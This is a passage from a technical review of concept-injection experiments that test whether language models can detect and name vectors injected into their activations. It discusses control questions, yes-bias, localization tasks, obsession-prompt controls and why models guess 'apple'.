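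A detection score can be misleading if it isn't corrected for the shift on control questions. Hahami and colleagues first calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest injection at the earliest layer, after adjusting for the model's initial preference for "no". But the injection raised L by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the controls. L also started at −3.96, so it averaged about −0.8 after the injection (own arithmetic), and the model would usually still have answered "no".

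"Yes-bias" describes only part of the results. From layer 8 onwards, the average injection slightly lowered L on both kinds of question, by 0.1 to 0.4. The vectors moved the answers to all questions in the same direction, towards "yes" in the early layers and towards "no" in the later ones.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports a net signal of −0.006 logits for the same model over the same 40 settings. The two papers share three authors, and the figures agree to within rounding, so this looks like the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* concludes that yes-or-no detection is confounded in small models generally, but it shows this for only one model.

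A replication in 14 open models from five families suggests that the problem varies widely between models. The average net signal was again about zero, at 0.01 logits with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But it ranged from +4.1 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.8 in one with 32 billion, so the average is almost useless for predicting the result in any particular model.

The same replication asked reversed questions, such as whether the Earth is round. A bias towards "yes" should have strengthened the correct answers. Instead, strong preferences in either direction tended to shrink towards zero, which fits Godet's explanation better.

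If injections shrink preferences, subtracting the shift on a control question can mislead. Suppose an injection halves L on every question. A detection question that starts at −4 moves to −2, a shift of +2, and a control question that starts at −10 moves to −5, a shift of +5. The net signal is −3, although the injection halved L on both questions. Obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, are therefore poor controls on their own. Better controls have about the same L as the detection question before any injection.

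A harder test was proposed in the discussion under Morris and Plunkett's post, in which the researcher injects one concept and asks the model about another. The replication in 14 models included a version of this test. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the named concept matched the injected one than when it didn't. Yes-bias would produce this result, but so would noticing a disturbance without being able to tell what it is about.

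### Unrelated questions in larger models

Lindsey ran his own control on Opus 4.1. He injected the concept vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the rate of "yes" answers did not rise. At high strengths the replies became incoherent and were neither "yes" nor "no", but this did not happen at strength 2, which he used for much of the main experiment. The control rules out a bias towards "yes" large enough to change the answers to those questions. Because he only counted answers, it can't rule out a smaller shift that changes only the answer to the detection question, as in the invented example.

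Theia Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, offers evidence against a general push towards agreement in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel turned the vector off before asking the question, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did in their experiments on the same model. With a prompt that explained how models could introspect, injecting a "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 53%. On unrelated questions with the same prompt, the probability rose only from 0.001% to 0.005%.

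Probabilities make this comparison look more one-sided than it is. In logits, the injection shifted the detection question by about 5.0 and the unrelated questions by about 1.6. For a "bread" injection, the shifts were about 3.5 and 1.1. This report calculated these figures from rounded averages, so they are approximate. Subtracting the shift on the unrelated questions leaves roughly two thirds of the effect on the detection question. A general weakening of the model's preferences can't explain the remainder, because the unrelated questions started much further from zero and should have moved more. However, the test is weakened by Vogel's exclusion of every question to which the uninjected model had more than a 1% chance of answering "yes", since a modest bias would change those answers most easily.

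In a reply to Godet, Vogel added that the amount of noise depends on the injection strength. At a strength of 500 instead of the usual 20, the "bread" injection made the same Qwen model say "yes" half the time, even without the explanation in the prompt, but the model then did the same on control questions, which it didn't do at 20. Detection results therefore need a control run at the same strength.

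Lederman and Mahowald put 20 simple questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected the ten concepts each model had detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 trials per question. Before injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 questions. After injection, its rate of "yes" stayed below 3% on 17 of these. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%, which may be connected with its tendency to guess "apple". Llama answered "no" to 19 questions before injection, and its rate of "yes" rose above 1% on only one, when it agreed in 11.2% of trials that snakes have eyelids.

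Without an injection, Qwen answered "yes" to two of the questions and Llama to one. Under injection, Qwen's rates of "yes" on those questions were 54.0% and 51.5%, and Llama's was 30.1%. A general push towards agreement should have kept these rates high, although the starting rates are uncertain because Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection.

These results, and the small effect in Gemma of the features that most promote "yes", make it unlikely that a simple, universal bias towards "yes" explains the larger models' answers. They don't rule out a bias that appears only with certain kinds of prompt.

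### Hands, cows and other models

The usual control questions differ from the detection question in setup as well as subject. Lindsey tells the model about injections before asking about one. The model gets no similar warning before a control question, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept this framing and changed the claim. In one version, the researcher says he can give the model the sensation of having hands and will do so on half of the trials, then asks, "Do you have hands you can feel right now?" Other versions ask about visual images, touch, and seeing the researcher's face. In the most absurd version, Donald Trump injects thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and the model has to say whether he is doing so now.

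At layer 30 and strength 6.0, an injected Qwen affirmed having hands in 29% of coherent replies and affirmed the cow story in 16.3%. It always rejected the cow story without an injection, so the vector caused those answers. At that setting, Qwen affirmed its own injections more often than it affirmed either claim, and its average rate for injections across strengths at layer 30 was 53.9%. The hands figure is still more than half that average, and the answers to the point-blank questions had not suggested a problem this large.

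Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is real at such settings because the detection rate exceeds every control. They also suggest that the model is more willing to accept a plausible claim, such as having an injected thought, than an impossible one, such as having hands. This suggestion weakens their argument, because if plausibility raises the rate of "yes" under injection, it could explain some of the gap between thoughts and hands without any detection.

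The hands question may also be too strict a control. If Qwen did detect a disturbance, and the researcher had just said that an intervention would feel like having hands, "yes" would be a reasonable inference from a real signal. The cow question avoids this problem, because a disturbance in Qwen is no reason to believe anything about a cow. Simply subtracting the rate of "yes" answers to either question would not give the true detection rate.

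The third-person control is harder to dismiss. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen or Llama while it read a transcript in which a researcher asks another model about injected thoughts. The transcript stops before the other model answers, so it contains no evidence either way. The injected model then had to judge whether the other model had received a thought. When the concept was injected at many of the layers, it said "yes" about the other model about as often as about itself, so a "yes" about itself is poor evidence of introspection at those layers.

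At other layers, mostly early ones, the models reported their own injections much more often than another model's. The first version of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* presented this gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. Lederman and Mahowald no longer trust that interpretation, because the third-person prompt was also much longer. When they gave Qwen a similar long prompt but told it that the model in the transcript was Qwen itself, reports at the early layers were about as rare as for the other model. The length of the prompt apparently produced much of the gap.

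They then tried a short third-person prompt with a second model called Chat, which had its own role in the dialogue. Qwen reported injections into Chat far more often than it had for the model in the long transcript, but often still less than for itself. The remaining gap gives some support to direct access. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the "chat" role was probably new to Qwen, so they put less weight on it than they once did.

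This also affects the main result. Lederman and Mahowald focused their later experiments and some of their controls on layers and strengths where third-person reports were low. Those reports were low partly because of the long prompt, so the chosen settings may be more biased than they seemed.

### Asking where or how strongly

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking a question that "yes" doesn't answer. Godet (2025), in *Introspection via localization*, shows a model five numbered sentences and injects a concept at the tokens of one of them. Godet also writes the start of the model's reply, up to "It is located in SENTENCE", so the next token has to be a number. The model's choice is

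answer = the position j with the highest logit(j)

An injection that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the choice unchanged. A bias towards a particular number doesn't raise accuracy above chance, because Godet injects at each of the five positions in turn, and a model that always says "2" scores exactly 20%.

Hahami and colleagues extended the test to ten sentences. They also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. The table gives some results from both groups.

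| Task | Model | Where injected | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 5 sentences | Gemma3-27B | Layer 18 of 62 | 98% | 20% |
| Which of 10 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 2 | 88% | 10% |
| Which of 10 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 4 | 65% | 10% |
| Stronger of two (7 against 3) | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 3 | 83% | 50% |
| Stronger of two (6 against 2) | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 3 | 73% | 50% |
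| Stronger of two (all pairs tested) | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 15 to 30 | 47% | 50% |

This is the same Llama model whose yes-or-no answers contained no net signal. It did have information about the injection and could use it to choose between sentences, but that information did not make "yes" any more likely for the detection question than for a question about breathing underwater.

The high scores come from favourable settings. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama found the right sentence out of ten in only 16.8% of trials before any training on the task, averaged over the layers and strengths tested. At their best settings, models with about 2 billion parameters or more did well, while Llama-1B stayed at or below chance. Godet puts the threshold lower, at around 1 billion.

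Llama-1B averaged 30.2% on the strength task, well under the 50% that a model would get by ignoring the injections. A preference for one position can't produce such a score, because the strengths were swapped halfway. The model must have tended to pick the weaker injection, so its answers depended on strength, but in the wrong direction. A model can therefore be sensitive to an injection without reporting it correctly.

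Injections succeed mostly in early layers, whereas Lindsey's best results came from about two thirds of the way through the model. Hahami and colleagues offer an explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention most to the altered sentence. The correct sentence number then emerged gradually. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens gave the right answer in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 leaves too few layers for the answer to emerge. They conclude that the model finds the altered sentence with the same general mechanisms it uses for ordinary text, without a special circuit for introspection.

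These tasks can't replace the yes-or-no question, because they presuppose an injection and so give no false-positive rate. A model that located every injection might still report injections that never happened. Llama-3.1-8B often made such false reports in the ten-word task of Zou and colleagues, which allowed the answer "none".

Godet claims that only true introspection can produce accuracy above chance. But an injection may make a sentence stand out, so that the model gives that sentence's number whatever the question is. This would be another form of causal bypassing. Godet checked for it by asking "Which sentence do you prefer?" under the same injections. The model then chose the injected sentence only at chance level, so it does not give that sentence's number in answer to every question.

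A commenter tried asking Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was abstract. The model picked the injected sentence at least as often as when the question was about injected thoughts. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have contained something like abstractness. Godet takes the result as further evidence of introspection, arguing that an injected thought might well seem abstract to the model. A simpler explanation is that the vector made the later layers process one sentence as more abstract. The model could then have answered a question about the text without representing anything about its own state.

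## Judging what was detected: an internal change or any oddity

If a model says "yes" to the question about injected thoughts, still answers "no" to unrelated questions under the same vector, and makes no false reports in control trials, it has detected something, but perhaps not an injection. In Lindsey's design every trial is either normal or injected, so "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. A model that can only tell usual from unusual would score as well as one that recognises a change to its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this problem and test for it with trials that are unusual but contain no injection.

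### An obsession in the prompt

On these extra trials, which they call the "gaslight" condition, Singh and colleagues leave the activations alone and add sentences to the prompt that push the model towards a concept. The model reads, for example, that it is obsessed with sushi, that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and that sushi is the key to happiness. The 32 concepts range from sushi and Zurich to vagueness and patience.

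The table uses invented numbers to show why the extra trials help. It gives the share of trials on which two imaginary models report an injection.

| Trial | Model that detects any oddity | Model that detects injections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0% |
| Injected | 60% | 60% |
| Obsession prompt, no injection | 60% | 0% |

The two models differ only in the last row. If an experiment has only normal and injected trials, every "yes" from either model is correct. If it also has as many obsession trials as injected ones, only half of the first model's "yes" answers are correct. In ordinary use, strange prompts are presumably far more common than injections, so the last row matters more than the first for judging reports.

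Singh and colleagues ask the question in two ways. In the two-option version, they tell the model that they will inject a thought on half of the trials, and it must say whether they did so on this one. In the three-option version, they tell it that a third of the trials will contain an injection, a third will contain a prompt manipulated to make the model talk about a certain word, and a third will contain neither. The model must begin its reply with the number of its chosen option, so a push towards the word "yes" can't produce a detection. The researchers randomised the order of the options because models were often sensitive to it.

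For most models, they added the vector only at the tokens of the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?". The answer is the first thing the model writes, so the model has no steered output to read back. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, where they also kept the vector on during the reply because injecting at the question alone had no effect, even with neutral prompts.

### What the models answered

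Four open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, often classified obsession prompts as injections, even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the options.

Llama-3.1-70B is the most informative case because, with two options, it reproduced Lindsey's basic result under both wordings tested, a plain instruction and a short conversation in which the model had already said "Ok". With three options and the conversational wording, it attributed real injections to the prompt about as often as to an injection. We would expect this from a model that detects something unusual and then guesses the cause.

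A model could score well above chance overall without being able to tell the two kinds of abnormal trial apart. If it recognised every normal trial and guessed between the other two options on the rest, it would be right on 67% of trials, twice the 33% expected by chance (own arithmetic). Accuracy therefore has to be read separately for each kind of trial.

Gemma-3-27B distinguished injected trials from normal ones only under the conversational wording, and it also failed to sort the three kinds of trial reliably. Qwen2.5-72B did not reproduce Lindsey's result even with two options. Its failure with three options is uninformative because it had detected nothing to classify.

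The researchers searched a range of layers and strengths and published each model's best settings, so badly chosen injections probably don't explain the failures. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and the wording of the prompt clearly affects the results. The results therefore show that some models confuse the two kinds of trial under some prompts, which is enough to make the control necessary in other experiments.

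### Is it really a false positive?

In the sense used for control trials, yes. The model claims that someone injected a thought into its activations, and nobody did. An obsession trial is a control trial with unusual text, and the share of such trials on which the model claims an injection is a false-positive rate:

P("injection" | obsession prompt, no injection)

But the claim has some basis, unlike a made-up apple. The prompt did make the concept more prominent by changing the activations, as any prompt does. With only two options, "I will inject a thought into your mind" arguably describes what happened better than "nothing happened" does, so I would put little weight on that error alone. With three options, the model no longer has this excuse, because one of the options is correct.

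In these trials, though, anyone who reads the sentences about sushi can pick "prompt manipulation" without access to the model's activations, and so could the model. When the model gets an obsession trial wrong, it has failed to use what it read, which is not itself a failure of introspection.

The three-option test can expose a report that is only about oddity, but passing it wouldn't prove that a model detected an internal change. The model could notice that something is odd, look for a cause in the prompt, find none, and answer "injection" by elimination.

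### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on the model's internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone.

An experiment can fail this condition even when its correct answers come from a model's activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured how strongly the activations encoded the true answer and the false one. They sorted each measure into three classes and asked the models to predict the class from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them.

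| Accuracy | Llama-3-70B, true answer | Llama-3-70B, false answer | Gemma-3-27B, true answer | Gemma-3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The models did no better than a classifier that had no information about their activations or even about the conflict in the prompt, so their success is no evidence that they detected their own internal states.

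Concept injection meets the condition by design. Let z be 1 on injected trials and 0 on normal ones. If the researcher chooses z at random and uses the same text either way, then

I(text; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The prompt says nothing about z, so a report that tracks z must draw on something else. The guarantee covers the prompt only. Once the model has written a few words under the vector, those words may give the injection away.

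### Second-order computation

The other condition is that the report has to come from a representation of another of the model's representations, something like "my normal representation was manipulated". A model injected with the sushi vector represents sushi. To meet this condition, it would have to represent that it is representing sushi, or that this representation is out of place. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the same distinction for people, saying that when we introspect, we attend to our mental states rather than to the things in the world that those states are about.

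Using activations isn't enough to count as introspection, since everything a transformer does uses them. A model that judges whether a film review is favourable also uses its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

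This is close to Lindsey's own criterion of metacognitive representation, which he doesn't claim to have demonstrated directly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define introspection by function and don't claim the strong kind. They object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests.

### A rule with a threshold

To show that accurate reports can't establish the second condition, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation vector, its length, exceeds a threshold:

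report "altered" if ‖h‖ > T

Such a rule could work very well. If the concept vector v is roughly perpendicular to h, as unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are, then

‖h + strength × v‖ ≈ √(‖h‖² + strength² × ‖v‖²)

An added vector as long as h would lengthen the result by about 41% (own arithmetic). With the threshold at 20% above the normal length, the rule would catch every such injection, and it would make no false reports if ordinary text never pushed the length past that threshold. Its reports would be accurate, would depend causally on the state, and wouldn't pass through the model's output. But the rule only responds to length, and nothing in it represents an alteration.

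Separating the norm from the injection would expose this rule. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at cases with a high norm but no intervention, and cases with an intervention but no high norm. A researcher could create the second kind by adding the concept vector and then shrinking the result to the activation's original norm, in which case the rule would detect nothing.

Real models don't appear to follow anything this crude. Zou and colleagues gave models a task with ten candidate words, using concepts chosen because the models located them well. The models located these injected concepts on 44% to 66% of trials on average. When the researchers instead added random directions of the same length, the models found the right position less often than the 10% expected by chance. In Gemma3-27B, too, the size of a concept vector hardly predicts whether the model reports the concept.

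This evidence doesn't refute the argument, because length was only an example. The model could instead have a feature that becomes active when a concept doesn't fit the context and that leads it to answer "yes". Such a feature would fit the results for random directions much better, and we still couldn't tell from the reports whether it represents anything about the model's own state.

This argument might prove too much, since any monitor, including one in a brain, consists of parts that respond to cues, and each part looks like a threshold when examined closely enough. Singh and colleagues don't try to settle what makes a state a representation, but they give the example of a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature explains nothing extra unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

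For a model, this suggests that a feature representing "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later computation should use it for more than producing one sentence, for example to hedge or to lower the model's confidence. When the abnormality and the cue don't occur together, the feature should follow the abnormality. Singh and colleagues regard such findings as stronger evidence, though still open to revision. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step towards such evidence, but its tests of the gates measured only answers about injected thoughts, so those tests don't show whether the model uses the same signal for anything else.

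### Does noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. Using Lindsey's criteria, they argue that a model has introspective access when it detects a change that arose inside it, if its report depends on that change, doesn't rely on rereading its own output, and does more than turn the change straight into an answer. A model that notices something odd about its state can meet that definition without knowing that a researcher caused the oddity.

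One of their controls loosely resembles a miniature obsession trial, though one stray word in a list is much less odd than a prompt full of sushi. They replaced a candidate word with the concept word, injected nothing, and found that the models seldom picked out its position. So the models weren't just reporting wherever the concept appeared. But we can't tell from the low accuracy how often they correctly answered "none", since they may have named some other position.

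Most of the disagreement is about the last part of their definition. The threshold rule turns a change directly into an answer, so Zou and colleagues would exclude it too. Their evidence that models do something more is that changing the gate heads can make a model answer "none" even when the location signal is present. But the gate could itself be a threshold, which would produce the same result. The two groups agree more about what would count as introspection than about whether anyone has shown it.

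Another reply is that a model might register its state correctly but misjudge where it came from. People can likewise know they have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning or it came up by itself. Psychologists call the ability to tell such origins apart source monitoring. Singh and colleagues take confusion between injections and prompts as a sign of general anomaly detection, and in an earlier version of their paper they called telling the two apart a minimal requirement for second-order processing. But they also conceded in that version that some prompts probably produce activations much like those under an injection, in which case no monitor could distinguish them from the activations alone.

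This reply seems right to me, so a model that fails the three-option test may still have a monitor. But when such a model outputs "I detect an injected thought", the report suggests only that something is unusual and doesn't establish that anyone changed the model's activations. Under either definition, that isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model has been tampered with.

### Damage and visible text

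An injection can also disrupt the model's processing in general, and it can leave traces in the words the model writes. Ferrara designed a control for each of these effects in his study of eight open models, whose answers were at chance level.

| Comparison | What it has in common with the injection | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession prompt | The concept | The model reports any unusual focus on a concept |
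| Random vector of the same length | The size of the change | The model reports any large change |
| Random vector matched for damage | The disruption it causes | The model reports that its processing is impaired |
| Observer who sees only the visible text | The words on the page | The model reads the change off its own output |

Researchers often compare a concept vector with a random vector of the same length, but vectors of the same length can have different effects on the network. Later layers may amplify one direction and barely respond to another, and other components can compensate for one that a researcher has disabled. Ferrara therefore uses random vectors meant to cause as much disruption downstream as the targeted change.

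Suppose a model reports an injection on 40% of trials with a concept vector, 5% with a random vector of the same length, and 35% with a longer random vector that disrupts the model as much as the concept vector does. Most of the gap between the first two rates, which would otherwise look like sensitivity to the concept, was then a response to disruption.

Ferrara matched the damage done by the random vector to that done by the targeted change in one model. In another, the random vector did slightly more damage, which makes the control too strict, because a model that detects damage would report the random vector more readily than the targeted change. For the remaining six models, he used random vectors of length one without matching the damage.

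The text-only observer is a copy of the model that sees just the visible output and answers the same question. Subtracting its score from the model's own leaves what the report adds:

added information = AUROC(model's report) − AUROC(observer)

In Lindsey's "amphitheaters" example, the model detected the injection only after producing the word. The observer would have detected it too, so the difference between them would be about zero.

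An observer isn't needed when there is no text to read. Ferrara asked some questions before the model had given any answer to its task, and others afterwards, with the task and answer still in view. In a variant, he hid both, which separates the effect of the delay from the effect of rereading.

His observer scores come from the weakest type of observer he defined. This makes the baseline too low, since a better observer might find more clues in the same text. His later pain study used a more direct comparison, in which the same model reported on the same transcript with and without the vector.

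Neither shortfall threatens Ferrara's null result, because these controls test whether an apparent success has another explanation, and the models' yes-or-no answers showed no success. The controls matter more for Qwen2.5-7B's lower confidence after an intervention, which damage alone could explain, and they would matter even more for a positive result like Lindsey's. Ferrara knew of no other design that scores a report against normal trials, damage-matched vectors and an observer limited to the visible text, and his own does so only in part.

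## Judging the concept the model names

A correct name is weaker evidence that a model detected an injected concept than it looks. If a researcher injects "bread" and the model reports an injected thought about bread, the name looks like the most convincing part of the answer because it is specific, correct and absent from the prompt. But the bread vector makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is.

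### The push towards the word

The push is simplest when the injection comes late in the model, where few layers remain before the final matrix turns the residual stream into scores. Ignoring rescaling and those remaining layers, the vector changes the score of a word by

change in logit(word) = strength × v · u(word)

where v is the concept vector and u(word) is the direction that the final matrix uses to score that word. Suppose "bread" has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of coming next, and the injection adds 8 to its logit. Its odds rise by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, and its probability goes from 0.01% to about 23%. After an opening such as "The thought is about", where almost any noun would fit, a smaller push can decide the word.

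*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concentrates on detection because it is unsurprising when a model writes "bread" after a bread vector is injected in a late layer. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions, its replies also mentioned the injected concept more often as the injection got stronger.

To measure how much the push contributes, a researcher can keep the injection, ask for something other than a report on thoughts, and count how often the concept still appears:

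extra naming = P(name | injection, question about thoughts) − P(name | injection, other prompt)

*Did I See It or Think It?* makes this comparison in vision-language models. Among the models that followed the other prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts. At one setting, in 34.7% of trials, it reported the injection and named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under the other prompt, so its extra naming was −5.4 points. It reported random vectors in only 9% of trials and never reported an injection when there was none. Its reports therefore did depend on the concept vector, even though it named the concept less often than the vector's direct effect on its output would predict.

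The other prompt has to give the model an equal chance to name a concept. If it calls for a sum while the question about thoughts calls for a noun, the difference will be positive simply because concepts are named with nouns.

### Detection and naming in two large models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* provides the largest collection of names. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 and 771 common English nouns) into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives their highest and lowest rates across layers, averaged over injection strengths.

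| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, highest | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Detection, lowest | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Correct name, highest | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Correct name, lowest | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |

In Llama both rates peak at layer 30, where about 41% of the reports named the right concept (own arithmetic). Qwen's two peaks are 40 layers apart, so dividing one peak rate by the other would not describe any real set of answers. Its naming rate also peaks among the layers where many replies are incoherent, so that figure rests on fewer usable replies. All the naming rates are generous because the judge was lenient.

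### Why the wrong name is so often "apple"

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those names (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%. "Dog" came second in Qwen, at 6.0%, and third in Llama, at 5.0%. "Apple" makes up 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles, so the models were not just choosing words at the rate people use them.

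Part of Qwen's habit shows up without injection. When Lederman and Mahowald asked it to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, compared with 35% when they asked for any noun and 2.4% when they asked for a random word. For Qwen, "apple" seems to be the standard example of a word, though only under some wordings.

When the model was asked about injected thoughts with nothing injected, the probability of "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the question alone doesn't trigger the habit. But they appear to have measured the probability at the start of the answer, and few answers begin with the concept. Measuring it after a scripted "Yes, I detect an injected thought about" would be more informative. Anthropic's researchers used that method to find that Sonnet 4.5 favoured "elephant".

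The habit doesn't explain Llama's answers. When asked to name a word, Llama gave "apple" a probability of 0.01% and preferred "Cloud", yet under injection it still guessed "apple" more than any other wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection may create conditions that favour "apple", but they leave the cause open.

The other wrong names also tend to be concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald used published ratings of how concrete and pleasant people find each word. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong names averaged 4.06 for concreteness on a five-point scale, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts, and 6.59 for pleasantness on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.79. Llama's wrong names were also more concrete, more pleasant and more common than the injected concepts. The differences in averages are modest, so many individual names won't fit the pattern.

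Lederman and Mahowald argue from this that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. A model that could partly read the content should make near misses, such as "rain" for "snow", so default answers like "apple" suggest that the model is guessing.

The grading weakens this argument. The judge is told to mark a name wrong only if it has no connection to the injected concept, so near misses count as correct and can't appear among the wrong names. The argument therefore depends on how often the wrong name is "apple", which the grading rule doesn't explain. A fairer test would check whether each name, right or wrong, is closer in meaning to the injected concept than to another concept picked at random from the list.

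"Apple" dominates Qwen's wrong names most where its detection looks most genuine. At layers 20 to 35 and the two highest strengths, it accounts for more than 85% of them. At these layers, Qwen also reported its own injections much more often than another model's, although prompt length explains much of that gap.

### Changing the names but not the detections

If one mechanism produced both the "yes" and the name, anything that helped or hindered one should affect the other about equally. Lederman and Mahowald ran three experiments to see whether they could affect the two differently.

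They first showed the models the answer by replacing the scripted "Ok." in Lindsey's prompt with the concept, so that the model seemed to have responded "Bread." for no reason. The table gives the largest improvement in each rate.

| | Detection | Correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% to 34.1% (layer 75) | 6.1% to 23.8% (layer 35) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% to 36.5% (layer 40) | 8.1% to 17.4% (layer 40) |

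Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. Neither model reported an injection in control trials, even though the transcript contained the stray word, so the word alone wasn't enough to make them report one.

The result is clearer for Qwen than for Llama, where the largest improvements differ by only 1.5 points. The visible word also gives away the second half of the question. Anyone who read the transcript and had to guess the injected thought would say "bread", and the model could do the same once it had said "yes". This supports the idea that models work out the name by other means, but a model with faint access to the content would benefit from the hint as well. We would learn more by showing one word, injecting another, and seeing which one the model names.

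In the second experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer, and searched the replies for the injected word instead of relying on the lenient judge. Detection hardly changed. At four layers they found no significant difference, and at most of the others the rate was only slightly higher with continuous injection. But stopping the injection sharply reduced mentions of the concept from layer 50 onwards, so much of the correct naming at those layers evidently depends on injecting the vector while the model writes.

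Between layers 20 and 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Whatever let Qwen produce the right word had already reached the later computation by the end of the prompt. Mentions may also have been too rare for a drop to show up, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that continued injection produces the names at these earlier layers.

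In the third experiment, Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts at layers 20 to 35 and counted how many words Qwen wrote before it first named a concept. Wrong names, including "apple", came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. For one layer and strength, they also had a judge read the replies from 2,915 coherent trials a little at a time. The claim of detection usually came first, often with the first token, followed by the wrong names and then the correct ones.

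The earliest a concept can appear in a standard reply is after about twelve words. In "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about apple", the name is the eleventh word. So a wrong name typically appears at the first opportunity, while a correct one tends to appear later, in a reply that did not name a concept at that point. Lederman and Mahowald think the model defaults to "apple" unless the injection is strong enough to prevent it.

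Some of the delay could come from the style of the replies. A model that begins by describing a sense of warmth and kneading will name "bread" late, after it has already written clues to the answer. Late correct names therefore raise a problem of internality, since by the fortieth word the model may be inferring the answer from its own text.

### Different layers and meaningless vectors

Detection and naming also depend differently on the injection layer in Gemma3-27B. When Macar and colleagues varied that layer, the detection rate peaked in the middle layers. Forced identification, in which the researchers write the claim of detection themselves and the model names the concept, kept rising towards the late layers. A late injection leaves fewer layers between the vector and the output, so this rise would occur if the vector simply pushed the model towards saying the word. It doesn't necessarily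 mean that the model recognises content in the late layers.

Detection and naming are not completely separate. With injections in the middle-to-late layers, the concepts Gemma detected more often were also the ones it named more often, so the two abilities may share some mechanisms there. Resetting the gates that hold Gemma to its default "no" also reduced both, though detection fell much further.

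Lindsey injected random vectors, which have no correct name, into Opus 4.1. The model noticed none of them until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he used in much of the main experiment. Even then, it noticed an injection in only 9 of 100 trials (a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 16%, own arithmetic). It noticed concept vectors with their signs reversed much more often, and at strength 4 it noticed them about as often as ordinary concept vectors.

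A reversed vector has no obvious meaning either, because Lindsey made each concept vector by subtracting the average of many other words. In both cases, the model still named things it claimed to notice, including "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", but Lindsey found no pattern in them. He suspects that the model confabulated the names and that the detections may have been genuine.

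When a random vector has no known meaning, nobody can say whether "Pennsylvania" is the wrong name for it. But a researcher could inject each vector many times and compare the names the model gives. If one vector kept producing "Pennsylvania" and another "water", the names would depend on what was injected. If the names for each vector kept changing, the model would be making them up.

### Information about which concept it was

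Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured that kind of dependence with known concepts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. As in their detection experiments, they switched the vector off before asking the question. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts plus "no injection", and it had to answer with a number. They shuffled the list and averaged over five orders, so a push towards the word "love" could not by itself produce the digit next to it.

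They read the probability of each digit at layer 62 of 64 with the logit lens, removed the "no injection" option, and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result is zero if the model gives the same answers whatever the researcher injects. With nine equally likely concepts, it can't exceed log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

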